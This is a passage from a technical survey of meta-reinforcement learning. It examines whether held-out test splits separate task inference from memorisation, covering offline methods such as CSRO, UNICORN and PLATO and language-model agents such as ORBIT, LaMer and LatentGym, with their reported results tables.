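Memorisation becomes possible when near-duplicates also look alike. For example, two rule sets might have the same starting objects and solution, and differ only in a dead-end rule. An agent could then recognise the task from its objects, as it could recognise a lever machine from its serial number. Such near-duplicates should be rare for long chains. Even the puzzle with the blue pyramid has about 11 million versions with different objects, before counting distractors. The shortest tasks are the most likely to have close copies in training, and they are also the easy tasks that dominate an average score.

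A safer method is to group rule sets that share a goal and a solution, ignoring distractors, and then assign whole groups to training or testing. AdA's test only rejected exact matches with training games, which guaranteed that each test game was new as a whole, though its parts were familiar. XLand's 12 kinds of object and seven kinds of condition allow only about 1,000 goals, so a typical goal appeared in about 500 of the 500,000 training games.

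Separate numbers may not even prevent exact duplicates. *Remember Less, Adapt Longer* (2026) uses task numbers 0 to 999,999 for training, 64 numbers from 1,000,000 for development and 256 from 5,000,000 for the final test. In one of its environments, the agent has to find a hidden key and then a hidden door in an 8×8 room. A task is defined by the starting cell, the key's cell and the door's cell, which gives at most 64³ = 262,144 different tasks. If each number draws these cells at random, the million training numbers cover about

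1 − e^(−1,000,000 / 262,144) ≈ 98%

of them. Nearly every final test task would then be identical to a task in the training range.

Despite this overlap, the agent has to search for the key and the door even when it has met the same combination of positions in training. It sees its own position but not theirs, and each starting cell occurs with thousands of such combinations. A high score would be good evidence of task inference, but weak evidence that the agent can handle tasks unlike those it practised.

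### Does a larger number of tasks produce inference?

The clearest recent evidence comes from networks that predict sequences. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, each task is a different set of probabilities for which symbol follows which. The fraction of training tasks that the transformer eventually memorises begins to fall once there are more than about 256 tasks. *An all-transistor physical-learning transformer can be trained to perform in-context learning* (2026) finds a similar transition in a circuit that labels examples. Training with 10 classes favours memorisation, while training with 100 makes memorisation harder and favours using the examples the circuit receives. Adding noise has a similar effect to adding classes.

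The sequence-prediction results also show that memorisation and inference can occur together. Transformers that had memorised their tasks inferred which one a sequence came from, then retrieved that task's probabilities. They did this even when they had enough internal space to represent a new task's probabilities directly. Their inference was limited to a fixed list of tasks, like that of an agent that searches only the 18 goal cells from its training.

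There is less evidence from agents, and it is more mixed. More variety in training helped AdA and the agents on ColorGrid, but training on extra skills made little difference to MAML on Meta-World. More training tasks seem to help when they vary the features that will be new in the test and when the agent can learn the tasks.

### GREMLIN: sixteen random games

*GREMLIN* (Gaspard, 2026) extends task generation by using random neural networks as games. It learns an update rule from these games, the part of a learning algorithm that determines how an agent's weights change after experience. A teacher network receives the agent's actions, rewards and predictions, and outputs targets for the agent to move towards. Meta-training adjusts the teacher so that agents following its targets earn more reward.

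To test the teacher, Gaspard freezes it and trains new agents from scratch for 4 million steps. These agents therefore adapt much more slowly than AdA, and do so by updating their weights.

Each game lasts 128 steps. At each step, the agent observes 32 numbers and the time remaining, then chooses one of four actions. One random network determines how the numbers change. Half the reward depends on whether the agent chooses the same action as a second random network, and half on a third network's score for the next state. Gaspard kept only games in which a standard algorithm could learn to beat constant actions and simple repeating patterns. Sixteen of the first 48 games to pass became the training games, and four of the other 32 served as held-out games.

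GREMLIN averaged 0.95 on the training games and 0.96 on the held-out ones, on a scale where random play scores 0 and DQN, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, scores 1. It transferred less well to six human-designed games. The table gives average returns over five agents, and the last column shows how far GREMLIN moved from the untrained teacher's score towards DQN's. Disco103 is an earlier rule learned from 103 human-designed games.

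| Game | Untrained teacher | GREMLIN | Disco103 | DQN | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −498.7 | −227.1 | −97.2 | −82.5 | 65% |
| LunarLander | −184.6 | 47.4 | 93.7 | 188.2 | 62% |
| Breakout | 1.4 | 3.5 | 1.6 | 9.2 | 27% |
| Space Invaders | 150.0 | 178.1 | 219.8 | 297.1 | 19% |
| Qbert | 160.8 | 281.9 | 873.6 | 409.0 | 49% |
| Seaquest | 74.9 | 189.5 | 440.5 | 388.5 | 37% |

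GREMLIN beat the untrained teacher on all six games, so something it learned from random networks was useful in these games. It scored below DQN on all six and below Disco103 on five. These scores are averages, and individual agents varied widely. In Space Invaders, three of the five agents scored between 271 and 284, close to DQN, while the other two scored 19 and 34, worse than with the untrained teacher.

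Disco103 used far more computation and a different kind of game, so its lead doesn't show that 103 games are better than 16. Gaspard proposes a more direct comparison between breadth and repetition. One teacher would train repeatedly on a fixed set of games, while another would keep getting new games that passed the same screen, with the same total number of training steps. Nobody has yet run this comparison for GREMLIN. The training run had room for roughly 700 agent lifetimes, or about 45 per game, so a teacher trained for breadth could have had a new game for every agent.

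The existing scores give some reason to expect only a modest benefit from generating more games. GREMLIN did as well on the four held-out generated games as on its sixteen training games, so there is no sign that it had memorised the training games, although four is a very small sample. Its losses came on games of a different kind, such as Acrobot, where an agent must build up momentum before it can reach the goal. The generated games give informative rewards at every step, so more games from the same generator would still lack problems like Acrobot.

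## Recorded data: recognising the data collector instead of the task

In offline meta-reinforcement learning, an agent learns from stored trajectories and does not interact with an environment until meta-testing. This suits fields such as healthcare and driving, where trial and error is dangerous. The ColorGrid recordings came from random movement, which does not depend on the task. For most offline datasets, experimenters instead train a separate policy on each task and record its behaviour. The task can then be identified from the recorded behaviour, so an agent can learn to recognise the policy that collected the data instead of working out the rewards or dynamics.

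### Two goals on a line

In the usual design, which follows PEARL, an encoder turns a batch of transitions, called the context, into a task vector z, and the policy acts on z and the current state. FOCAL, an early method from 2021, trains the encoder to give similar vectors to contexts from the same task and different vectors to contexts from different tasks. In *Towards an Information Theoretic Framework of Context-Based Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) explain that this can fail when the collectors for different tasks visit different states, because the encoder can then tell the tasks apart from states and actions alone and may learn to ignore the rewards.

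Suppose a robot starts at position 0 on a line. The goal is at −3 or 3, and the reward after each step is minus the distance to the goal. Each collector already has its task's goal position and moves the robot straight there.

| Task | Recorded positions | Recorded rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Goal at −3 | −1, −2, −3 | −2, −1, 0 |
| Goal at 3 | 1, 2, 3 | −2, −1, 0 |

The rewards are the same in both recordings, but the sign of the position always identifies the task. An encoder that uses only positions therefore makes no mistakes in training.

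At meta-testing, the goal is at 3 but the exploring robot happens to step left to −1, where it receives a reward of −4. That reward means the goal is four steps away, so it can only be at 3. But the encoder infers a goal at −3 from the negative position. The policy then moves the robot further left, producing more negative positions that seem to confirm the mistake.

The usual Bayesian update leaves out the agent's policy, because an agent that doesn't know the task can't reveal it through its actions. A collector trained on the task can. For recorded data, the update needs an extra factor:

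b′(w) ∝ b(w) × P(x′, r | x, a, w) × π_w(a | x),

where π_w is the collector for task w. If each collector steps towards its goal 90% of the time, one step to the left makes the left-hand goal nine times as likely relative to the other, and three steps make it 729 times as likely. That inference is correct for the recordings. It is wrong at meta-testing, when the agent chooses its own steps, but an encoder trained on recordings has no reason to drop it.

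This is task leakage through the data. Unlike in complete memorisation, the agent uses its history, but it recognises the data collector from that history instead of the task.

### Removing the collector from the estimate

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Context Shift Reduction for Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, call the mismatch between collector and explorer *context shift*. Their method, CSRO, keeps FOCAL's objective and adds a penalty on what z reveals about the collector. A second network tries to guess z from states and actions alone. The penalty is

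E[log q(zᵢ | sᵢ, aᵢ)] − E[log q(zⱼ | sᵢ, aᵢ)],

which measures how much better the guess fits the matching vector zᵢ than vectors zⱼ from the whole set of contexts. On the line, the second network could guess a position-only z perfectly, so the penalty would be high. To reduce it, the encoder has to use something that states and actions don't predict, such as the reward.

At the start of a test, CSRO also explores at random before updating its estimate of the task, as *Behavior-Invariant Task Representation Learning with Transformer-based World Models for Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes. An agent that instead starts by guessing a task and acting on the guess produces data resembling that of one of the training collectors. *Entropy Regularized Task Representation Learning for Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2024) removes information about the collector from z in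 another way. Given z, a generator produces actions like those of the collectors, and the encoder learns to make these actions as varied as possible, because a z with no information about the collector can't narrow them down.

Li and colleagues put several of these methods into one framework. They divide each transition into a behaviour part B, the state and action, and a task part T, the reward and next state. The information that z holds about the context X then splits in two:

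I(z; X) = I(z; T | B) + I(z; B).

The first term is the information z gains from rewards and state changes once the state and action are known. The second includes traces of the data collector. FOCAL maximises the sum, so it can increase its objective by increasing the second term alone. The 2022 method CORRO maximises only the first term, by comparing real transitions with generated ones that have the same state and action but an outcome from another task. CSRO maximises a weighted mixture of FOCAL's and CORRO's objectives. Li and colleagues prove that, up to a constant, the information z holds about the task itself, I(z; M), lies between CORRO's objective and FOCAL's.

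The proposed method, UNICORN, has two versions. The self-supervised version combines FOCAL's objective with a decoder that must predict the reward and next state from z, the state and the action. The supervised version trains z to predict the task identifier, which is a direct way to maximise I(z; M).

The line example shows a limit of this second approach. A z that depends only on position identifies both training tasks perfectly, so I(z; M) is already at its maximum of 1 bit even though the encoder ignores rewards. The decoder would not help either, because position −1 always comes with a reward of −2 in the recordings. Whatever the objective, the encoder cannot learn what a reward of −4 at that position means if the data contain no such case, so the collectors for different tasks have to visit some of the same positions.

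### Swapping the collector

Li and colleagues tested the methods on simulated robots, with 20 training tasks and 20 randomly drawn test tasks per environment. Their recordings covered each collector's whole training, from random to expert behaviour, which gives some of the necessary overlap. In the first test, the context for each task came from a familiar kind of collector. In the second, it came from the collectors for all the tasks, so a collector trained to run left might gather the context for a task that rewards running right. The table shows average returns; higher is better.

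| Method | Cheetah direction, familiar | Cheetah direction, swapped | Ant direction, familiar | Ant direction, swapped | Walker physics, familiar | Walker physics, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FOCAL | 1186 | 861 | 217 | 173 | 308 | 286 |
| CORRO | 704 | 245 | 148 | 120 | 277 | 213 |
| CSRO | 1180 | 458 | 276 | 233 | 310 | 279 |
| UNICORN, supervised | 1296 | 1130 | 250 | 239 | 322 | 312 |
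| UNICORN, self-supervised | 1307 | 1296 | 267 | 236 | 419 | 407 |

On the cheetah, swapping collectors lowered CSRO's score by 722 points and self-supervised UNICORN's by only 11. The simulated cheetah moves in a vertical plane, so presumably it can only run forwards or backwards, and both test directions also occurred in training. If so, the drop comes from the change of collector, not from new tasks.

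The score of a transformer that received the raw context as a prompt fell even further, from 1176 to −25. When Li and colleagues gave a transformer UNICORN's task vector instead, its score fell only from 1233 to 1186. The information the encoder learns to extract evidently matters more than the type of network that acts on it.

The framework predicts the ranking of the older methods less well. It implies that CORRO should withstand a change of collector better than FOCAL, but with swapped collectors CORRO scored lower than FOCAL in five of the six environments. CSRO beat FOCAL in only three. One reason may be that an objective can reward the right information and still be hard to optimise. CORRO depends on a generator of false transitions, which Li and colleagues consider difficult to train when the collectors' data barely overlap or look alike.

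### A more flexible estimate

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Flow-Based Task Inference and Adaptive Correction*, focus on the shape of the estimate. Many encoders output a bell curve over z, which fits badly if the plausible tasks form several separate groups. Their agent, FLORA, draws z from a bell curve and passes it through a chain of reversible steps,

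f(z) = z + u × l(w·z + b),

where l is a smooth function and u, w and b are learned. Each step bends the distribution a little, so a chain of them can produce complicated shapes. FLORA also lowers its value estimates for actions that the recordings don't support.

The researchers tested FLORA on eight Meta-World skills separately, with 40 training variations and 10 held-out variations per skill. The table gives the success rates in per cent for three of these skills and the average over all eight.

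| Method | Push | Slide plate back | Close a door | Average of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSRO | 21.0 | 51.8 | 74.2 | 74.1 |
| UNICORN | 49.6 | 37.3 | 83.1 | 76.1 |
| FOCAL | 45.6 | 61.8 | 91.6 | 80.1 |
| FLORA | 50.1 | 73.3 | 95.0 | 85.9 |

FLORA had the highest average on every skill, although it led UNICORN by only half a point on pushing. On a simpler problem, moving a point to a goal, CSRO had a better mean return than FLORA (−186 against −198), but this test used only two held-out tasks.

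Surprisingly, FOCAL, which has no protection against the shortcut, did better overall than CSRO and UNICORN. The source of the context may explain this. For each held-out variation, the agents received recordings from policies trained on that same variation, so traces of the collector were still a useful clue and removing them could only lose information. The main comparison doesn't test what happens when the collector changes. In a further experiment, FLORA did worse, and its results varied more, when an exploring policy gathered the context online. A flexible distribution can represent an estimate more accurately, but it doesn't train the encoder to ignore the collector.

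### Twenty tasks in the middle, ten at the edges

Even an encoder that ignores the collector may not be enough. Jeong, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimistic Latent Task-aware Optimization for Robust Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, point out that an extreme task can produce a vector z unlike any from training, and the policy has never learned to act on it. They test this with a deliberately hard split. Most of its environments place 40 tasks at equal intervals along a parameter. The agent trains on 20, the test uses 10 at the extremes, and the 10 in between go unused. For the cheetah's target speed, the groups are:

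- training: 1.1 to 3.0;
- unused: 0.6 to 1.0 and 3.1 to 3.5;
- held out: 0.1 to 0.5 and 3.6 to 4.0.

The unused tasks guarantee a gap between the training tasks and the test tasks, whereas a random 20:10 split of the same grid would put most test speeds between two training speeds.

The paper's method, PLATO, starts from CSRO's encoder and invents tasks outside the training range, much as Lee and Chung's agent practised on imaginary goals. It pushes each task vector away from the centre of the training vectors:

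z′ = z + α × σ × (d / d̄)² × n.

Here d is the vector's distance from the centre, d̄ is the average distance, σ is the spread of the distances, n is the outward direction, and α sets the strength of the push. A vector at twice the average distance moves four times as far as one at the average distance. Ten learned models then predict short trajectories for the invented task, and the policy learns less from steps where their predictions disagree.

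PLATO had the highest average return on the held-out tasks in all eight locomotion environments. The table compares it with CSRO in four of them.

| Environment | CSRO, training range | CSRO, held out | PLATO, training range | PLATO, held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, direction | 547 | −17 | 617 | 139 |
| Cheetah, speed | −68 | −188 | −61 | −179 |
| Hopper, body mass | 556 | 494 | 584 | 508 |
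| Walker, friction | 386 | 361 | 682 | 649 |

PLATO extrapolates better than the other methods, but if the returns are plain sums of the rewards the paper defines, it does no better in these two environments than simple strategies that don't extrapolate. The ant gets 1 point per step for not falling, so standing still for 200 steps would earn about 200, more than PLATO's 139. A cheetah that ran at the nearest training speed would miss the held-out target speeds by 0.8 on average and score about −160 before other penalties, slightly better than PLATO's −179.

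The split also suits PLATO, which pushes outwards, because the held-out tasks lie outside the range of the training tasks. When Jeong and colleagues trained an ant on distant goals and held out nearer ones, random pushes worked better than outward ones. In the main tests, the context came from the same kind of collector as in training, so these tests don't show how PLATO performs when both the task and the collector are new.

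### Ten domains, each with its own split

*Vintix II* (Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues, 2026) trained one transformer on recordings from 209 tasks in ten domains and held out 46 others. The network receives a shuffled set of past observations, actions and rewards, and a new observation, and learns to predict what an expert would do. To record a wider range of situations, the researchers added varying amounts of noise to the expert's actions, then labelled each situation with the action the expert would have chosen.

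In tests, the agent either received expert demonstrations of the held-out task or started with an empty context and gathered its own evidence. With demonstrations, recognising the collector's behaviour is a legitimate strategy, because copying that behaviour solves the task. Starting with an empty context removes that help, which makes it the better test of task inference.

Each domain has its own rule for choosing test tasks. In the table, 0% is random play and 100% is the expert's score.

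| Domain | Training and held-out tasks | What was held out | Held-out score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CityLearn, energy use in homes | 20 to 4 | The last two months of two datasets | 78% with demonstrations |
| HumEnv, humanoid movement | 15 to 3 | One pose and two movements | 0%, 10% and 20% from a cold start |
| SinerGym, heating and cooling | 22 to 11 | Mixed weather, for familiar building types | 92% with demonstrations |
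| Industrial-Benchmark, machine control | 16 to 5 | Settings above the training range | 100% on all five from a cold start |
| Meta-World, robot arm | 45 to 5 | The five ML45 test skills | 0% to 60% from a cold start |

The HumEnv split is uncertain. The paper's text gives 15 training tasks, but its dataset summary lists 12, and only 12 fits the total of 209. One rotation task also appears in both the training and test results.

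Polubarov and colleagues report that the agent scored as well from a cold start as with demonstrations in eight of the ten domains. The exceptions were Meta-World and a set of two-handed manipulation tasks, where the agent scored below random play on two held-out tasks. Equal scores can mean that the agent infers the task well by itself, that the task needs little inference, or that neither the agent's own experience nor the demonstrations help. In MetaDrive, a driving simulator, the agent scored 102% on new maps with demonstrations. A good driver can follow a new road by looking at it, so this score is little evidence that the agent learned anything from the context. Increasing the demonstrations from 500 steps to 4,000 improved results in only three domains. Withholding the context throughout each test would show how much of each score depends on it.

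### The same ratio with different tests

CityLearn's 20 to 4 split and HumEnv's stated 15 to 3 split have the same 5:1 ratio, but CityLearn's held-out months involve the same homes and objective as its training months, whereas HumEnv tests movements that the agent may never have practised. SinerGym's 22 to 11 split and Jeong and colleagues' 20 to 10 split also share a ratio, 2:1. SinerGym trains in hot and cool weather and tests familiar buildings in mixed weather, while Jeong and colleagues test parameters well beyond the training range.

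Jeong and colleagues also report two tests with the same training tasks and the same ratio of training to test tasks, 20 to 10. They trained agents to reach 20 goals near the centre of a box with a robot arm, then tested them on two groups of 10 goals. On the 10 goals just outside the training region, PLATO succeeded 53% of the time and the next best method 43%. On the 10 goals at the corners, almost twice as far out as the training region extends, no method succeeded more than 10% of the time. The ratio alone therefore could not have predicted which test the agents would fail.

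## Language-model agents: held-out games and task types

Most of the agents described so far began meta-training with random weights, whereas a language model starts with knowledge from a large amount of text. This knowledge can help with new tasks, but it makes a held-out score harder to interpret, because that text may include a great deal about a game that experimenters kept out of meta-training.

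### Several attempts in one context

A language model chooses each action by writing text based on its context, the text it can currently read. The context can hold a whole trial, with each episode followed by its outcome. The weights stay fixed during the trial, so the context carries information from one episode to the next, as the hidden state does in RL².

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the model starts each episode with an empty context and learns only from that episode's reward, so a move that reveals something useful but loses the game earns no credit. Meta-RL gives such a move credit if it leads to success in a later episode.

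ORBIT, introduced in *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, February 2026), sets the reward for a trial equal to the number of episodes in which the agent succeeds. The training algorithm runs four trials on the same task and scores each one by subtracting the average reward of the four from its own reward. If the trials contain 0, 1, 1 and 2 successes, the average is 1 and the scores are −1, 0, 0 and 1. Training then makes every action in the best trial more likely, including the actions in an episode that failed before the two successes. The score doesn't separate the actions that helped from those that didn't, so the benefit of useful exploration becomes clear only over many trials.

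LaMer, a method from December 2025, gives separate credit to each action. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, define the return of an action in episode n as

G = g(n) + γ × g(n+1) + γ² × g(n+2) + …,

where g(n) is the return from the rest of the current episode, the other g terms are the returns of later episodes, and γ is usually 0.6. A success pays 10, and the trial ends as soon as the agent succeeds. If we ignore discounting within an episode, an action in a failed first episode earns 6 when the second episode succeeds and 3.6 when only the third does. Ordinary reinforcement learning would give it 0. Succeeding at once still pays most, so the agent has no reason to waste its first attempt.

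### ORBIT: five training games, two held-out games

Lin and colleagues trained ORBIT on rock-paper-scissors, Minesweeper, Hangman, Wordle and a simplified Blackjack, and held out Mastermind and Maze. Each game is a task family, and each hidden word, board or code is a task. They used 512 tasks for each training game and 256 for each test game. Each trial has three episodes with the same hidden answer, because longer trials might not fit in the model's context.

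They decided against testing larger Minesweeper boards or longer Wordle words because success on such variants quickly approaches its maximum, which makes adaptation hard to distinguish from memorisation.

The main experiments used Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. The baseline was the same model trained on the same games with ordinary single-episode reinforcement learning. The table shows how often each agent succeeded in the third episode.

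| Agent | Maze | Mastermind |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 22% | 27% |
| Single-episode training | 45% | 21% |
| ORBIT | 55% | 59% |

Lin and colleagues report the results for the first two episodes only as curves. ORBIT's success rate rises with each episode in both games, while the baseline's levels off or falls.

Memorised answers can't explain these results, because neither test game appeared in training. The agent also had little chance to memorise its training tasks. Training ran for 100 steps of 64 trials, with four trials per task, so it covered at most 1,600 of the 2,560 training tasks.

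Larger models gained most in the third episode, and a version with 14 billion parameters matched GPT-5.2, one of the leading models at the time. However, to compare model sizes, Lin and colleagues used each model from the point in training where it had its best third-episode score on the test games, which makes those scores somewhat too high. The scores in the table come from the end of training, so they don't have this problem.

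### A Mastermind score that requires memory

The Mastermind result is stronger evidence than it appears, because one can calculate the best possible score for a player who forgets earlier episodes.

The code consists of three different digits from 1 to 6, so there are 6 × 5 × 4 = 120 possible codes. After each guess, the player learns how many digits are in the right place and how many are in the code but in the wrong place. The player has three guesses per episode.

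The first guess is correct for one code. Otherwise, the player gets one of eight possible replies, which divide the other 119 codes into groups of 36, 27, 18, 18, 9, 6, 3 and 2. Within a group, the second guess can be correct for only one code, and the third for at most one code after each of the eight possible replies to the second. The player can therefore solve at most nine codes in any group. The total is at most

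1 + 9 + 9 + 9 + 9 + 9 + 6 + 3 + 2 = 57 codes,

or 47.5% of the 120. ORBIT's 59% is well above this limit, and with 256 test trials the difference is too large to be luck. The agent must have used information from earlier episodes. The other two agents scored below the limit, so their scores don't show whether they used any.

ORBIT is still far from ideal play. The first two episodes allow six guesses in total, which should be enough for a careful player to identify the code before the third begins.

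The evidence from Maze is weaker. The agent sees only the four cells next to it and has nine moves to reach the goal. Lin and colleagues counted how many new cells each agent visited in the second episode after failing in the first. The untrained model visited 1.6, the single-episode agent 4.1 and ORBIT 4.7, so most of the increase also occurred without multi-episode training. These averages cover different sets of mazes because the agents failed on different ones. The agent is also instructed to use what it learned in earlier episodes, so it did not have to discover this strategy in training.

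### LaMer: retries, harder boards and new chores

Jiang and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, on four kinds of problem: Sokoban, in which the player pushes boxes onto targets; Minesweeper; Webshop, a simulated online shop; and ALFWorld, a set of household chores described in text. After a failed episode, LaMer writes a reflection on what went wrong and can read it during the next attempt. Training rewards the reflection according to how well that attempt goes.

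The comparison with ordinary reinforcement learning is fair in its use of data, because for each task LaMer generates eight trials of up to three episodes and the baseline generates 24 separate episodes. LaMer takes about twice as long to train because it has to run the episodes of a trial one after another.

The table gives the percentage of tasks solved within one, two and three attempts. The baseline is the best of four standard algorithms.

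| Problem | Agent | One attempt | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | Baseline | 41.6 | 43.6 | 44.1 |
| Sokoban | LaMer | 42.4 | 52.0 | 55.9 |
| Minesweeper | Baseline | 52.0 | 54.9 | 55.1 |
| Minesweeper | LaMer | 44.1 | 66.4 | 74.4 |
| Webshop | Baseline | 73.4 | 74.6 | 75.2 |
| Webshop | LaMer | 67.8 | 84.4 | 89.1 |

These scores are cumulative, so they can't fall, and even an agent that forgets everything can raise them by retrying. How often an agent recovers from a failure is more informative. After failing once, LaMer succeeded on its second attempt in 17% of Sokoban tasks, 40% of Minesweeper tasks and 52% of Webshop tasks. The baseline succeeded in 3%, 6% and 5%.

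Even this large difference doesn't prove that LaMer learned from its failures. Jiang and colleagues found that LaMer's play was more varied than the baseline's, and an agent that plays differently each time will sometimes succeed on a retry by chance. In Minesweeper, LaMer succeeded in 44% of first attempts and in 40% of second attempts after a failure, which an agent without memory could also do. Testing LaMer without its earlier attempts and reflections would show whether it learned from them.

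There is some indirect evidence that memory matters. Jiang and colleagues also trained versions of the agent that could read only their reflections or only the transcripts of earlier attempts. With reflections alone, the agent solved 56.4% of Sokoban tasks and 80.5% of Minesweeper tasks within three attempts, compared with 34.8% and 69.5% with transcripts alone. What the agent could read about its failures evidently affected either its play or how well it trained. In Sokoban, though, the whole board is visible, so the agent has no hidden task to infer and its reflections can only help it plan better.

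Two other tests go beyond the training conditions. One uses harder versions of known games, a form of parametric variation. In the version submitted to a 2026 conference, *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2026), Sokoban has two boxes in training and up to five in testing, and Minesweeper has three mines in training and up to six in testing. Both agents got worse as the boards got harder, but LaMer led by about 10 percentage points on the hardest Sokoban boards and about 5 on the hardest Minesweeper boards.

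The other test holds out whole types of chore in ALFWorld. Jiang and colleagues trained on moving an object, examining it under a light, cleaning it and heating it, and held out cooling an object and moving two objects. LaMer succeeded on 81.0% of cooling tasks and 50.2% of two-object tasks, compared with 58.1% and 36.0% for the baseline. Averaging over the types gives the following success rates.

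| Agent | Four training types | Two held-out types | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 59.5% | 32.0% | 27.5 |
| Baseline | 83.3% | 47.1% | 36.2 |
| LaMer | 94.4% | 65.6% | 28.8 |

The untrained model, which had no chance to memorise the training chores, scores 27.5 points lower on the held-out chores, so those chores are harder. LaMer's similar gap of 28.8 points is therefore not good evidence of memorisation. LaMer's training raised success by 34.9 points on the training types and 33.6 on the held-out ones. The baseline's training raised it by 23.8 and 15.1, so much less of the baseline's improvement transferred.

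The new chores are similar to the old ones. To heat an object, the agent has to find it, take it to an appliance and put it somewhere. Cooling follows the same steps with a different appliance. The agent also reads the goal in its instructions, so the hidden information is mainly where things are. If the agent had three attempts at each task, as in the other environments, part of LaMer's lead may also come from retrying.

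### Learning to write better instructions

*Training Language Agents to Learn from Experience* (Shalev, Ding and Jamnik, 2026) uses the same four-to-two split of ALFWorld task types but trains a different part of the system. One copy of a language model, the actor, does the chores, and its weights never change. A second copy, the reflector, is trained to read a batch of three or five attempts and rewrite the actor's instructions. The actor then gets one attempt at each chore in a new batch of the same type. Knowing where a mug was in the earlier batch doesn't help with the new chores, so the reflector has to find advice that applies to the whole type.

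Training changes only the reflector's weights. It rewards new instructions that raise the actor's score when the actor repeats the previous batch.

Shalev and colleagues held out whole types of chore because holding out only individual chores would have let the reflector memorise good instructions for each type and repeat them without learning anything from the attempts. This would be memorisation in Yin and colleagues' sense.

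They also split eight small tasks from MiniHack, a dungeon game, into four for training and four for testing. The table shows the actor's success rates on all six held-out types, with five attempts per batch.

| Held-out type | Original instructions | Untrained reflector | Trained reflector |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld: cool an object | 13.3% | 38.8% | 48.0% |
| ALFWorld: move two objects | 27.7% | 28.3% | 41.2% |
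| MiniHack: cross a dark room | 35.0% | 42.8% | 48.1% |
| MiniHack: read an item | 29.1% | 32.2% | 40.0% |
| MiniHack: put on an item | 24.8% | 22.8% | 34.1% |
| MiniHack: zap a wand | 10.4% | 23.1% | 27.8% |

With three attempts per batch, the trained reflector did better on five of the six types.

Each reflector wrote ten sets of instructions per run. Shalev and colleagues reported the best set, which they chose and scored on the same chores, so luck inflates both reflectors' scores. Because both reflectors had the same advantage, the difference between them is more reliable than the improvement over the original instructions.

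Shalev and colleagues tested the MiniHack reflectors on ALFWorld. The version trained on batches of five beat the untrained model on four of the six task types, while the one trained on batches of three did worse than the untrained model on all six. Evidently, what a reflector learns can transfer to a very different setting, but not reliably.

*Meta-TTL* (Lou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) improves a *meta-prompt*, a text about how to learn from an attempt, without changing any model weights. In the main experiments, Gemini 3 Flash plays the game, and GPT-5 follows the meta-prompt to rewrite Gemini's instructions after each episode. During meta-training, a language model reads a complete trial and proposes a new version of the meta-prompt. Meta-TTL keeps the new version only if it leads to better scores on validation tasks. The meta-prompt stays fixed during meta-testing.

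For one test, Lou and colleagues used six text adventures. They trained on *Detective*, *Zork 1* and *Temple*, and held out *Balances*, *Library* and *Zork 3*. A trial lasts six episodes, and later episodes count for more:

score = (1 × J₁ + 2 × J₂ + … + 6 × J₆) / (21 × Jmax),

where J₁ to J₆ are the points earned in each episode and Jmax is the most a game allows. An agent that always earns half the points scores 0.5. One that earns nothing five times and then gets every point scores 6/21, or 0.29.

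| Game | Fixed instructions | Unimproved meta-prompt | Meta-TTL |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Balances* | 0.142 | 0.200 | 0.292 |
| *Library* | 0.184 | 0.409 | 0.522 |
| *Zork 3* | 0.356 | 0.248 | 0.427 |
| Held-out average | 0.228 | 0.286 | 0.414 |
| Training average | 0.195 | 0.215 | 0.396 |

The last two columns use the same two models, so the difference between the columns comes from the improved meta-prompt. However, three games are a small sample, and *Zork 3* is a sequel to one of the training games. On *Zork 3*, the existing method EvoTest scored 0.423, almost the same as Meta-TTL.

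Researchers can read a written meta-prompt and check it for memorised facts. Lou and colleagues found many facts about particular games, including solutions, in the prompts written by GEPA, another method for improving prompts. Meta-TTL's prompts mostly contain general advice, such as trying uncertain moves at points where failure does little harm. With a small model in GPT-5's role, GEPA's prompts scored 0.152 on the training games and 0.198 on the held-out games, while Meta-TTL's scored 0.164 and 0.232.

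### LatentGym: a hidden rule across ten games

In ORBIT's Mastermind, an agent that has found the code only has to repeat it. *LatentGym* (Mittal, Castellani and colleagues, June 2026) requires more, because it gives the agent ten games of one kind whose answers differ but all follow a hidden rule. The hidden rule is the task, and each game is an episode. In one example, the agent has to guess a number from 1 to 1,000 and learns after each guess whether the answer is higher or lower. The hidden rule is that the answer is always 592, 781 or 926.

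The benchmark has seven kinds of game, including Wordle, Mastermind and the secretary problem. In the secretary problem, the player sees 20 candidates one at a time and must accept one without going back to earlier ones. Because the experimenters know the rule, they can check whether an agent has found it and whether the agent acts on it.

Mittal and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all since superseded, and found three kinds of failure. Without a hint that the games were related, the models often treated each one as new. With a hint, they sometimes identified the pattern but didn't use it. In one trial, all the answers lay between 1,400 and 2,400. Gemini correctly identified earlier answers as far below the upper limit of 10,365, but still opened with 5,365. Telling a model the rule sometimes made it play worse, because it applied the rule too rigidly.

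These failures have little effect on the score, at least in number guessing. Each guess lowers the score by 0.02 points out of 1. Knowing that the answer lies in a range a tenth as wide saves a little over three guesses, so a model that searches carefully but ignores the pattern loses only about 0.07 points.

Mittal and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B either on complete trials of ten games, which they call cross-task RL, or on single games. For each kind of game, they trained on three rules and held out a fourth. The table gives total rewards over ten games under the held-out rule, out of a maximum of about 10.

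| Game | Untrained | Single games | Complete trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number guessing | 2.82 | 4.03 | 6.11 |
| Mastermind | 3.46 | 3.48 | 4.29 |
| Hangman | 5.54 | 5.90 | 6.84 |
| Word ladder | 7.42 | 9.25 | 9.35 |
| Secretary problem | 4.33 | 4.43 | 4.31 |
| Wordle | 2.13 | 3.07 | 5.07 |

The agent trained on complete trials did best in five of the six games. But it also had ten times as much practice, because each of its training steps included 2,560 games, against 256 for the agent trained on single games. LaMer's comparison avoids this problem.

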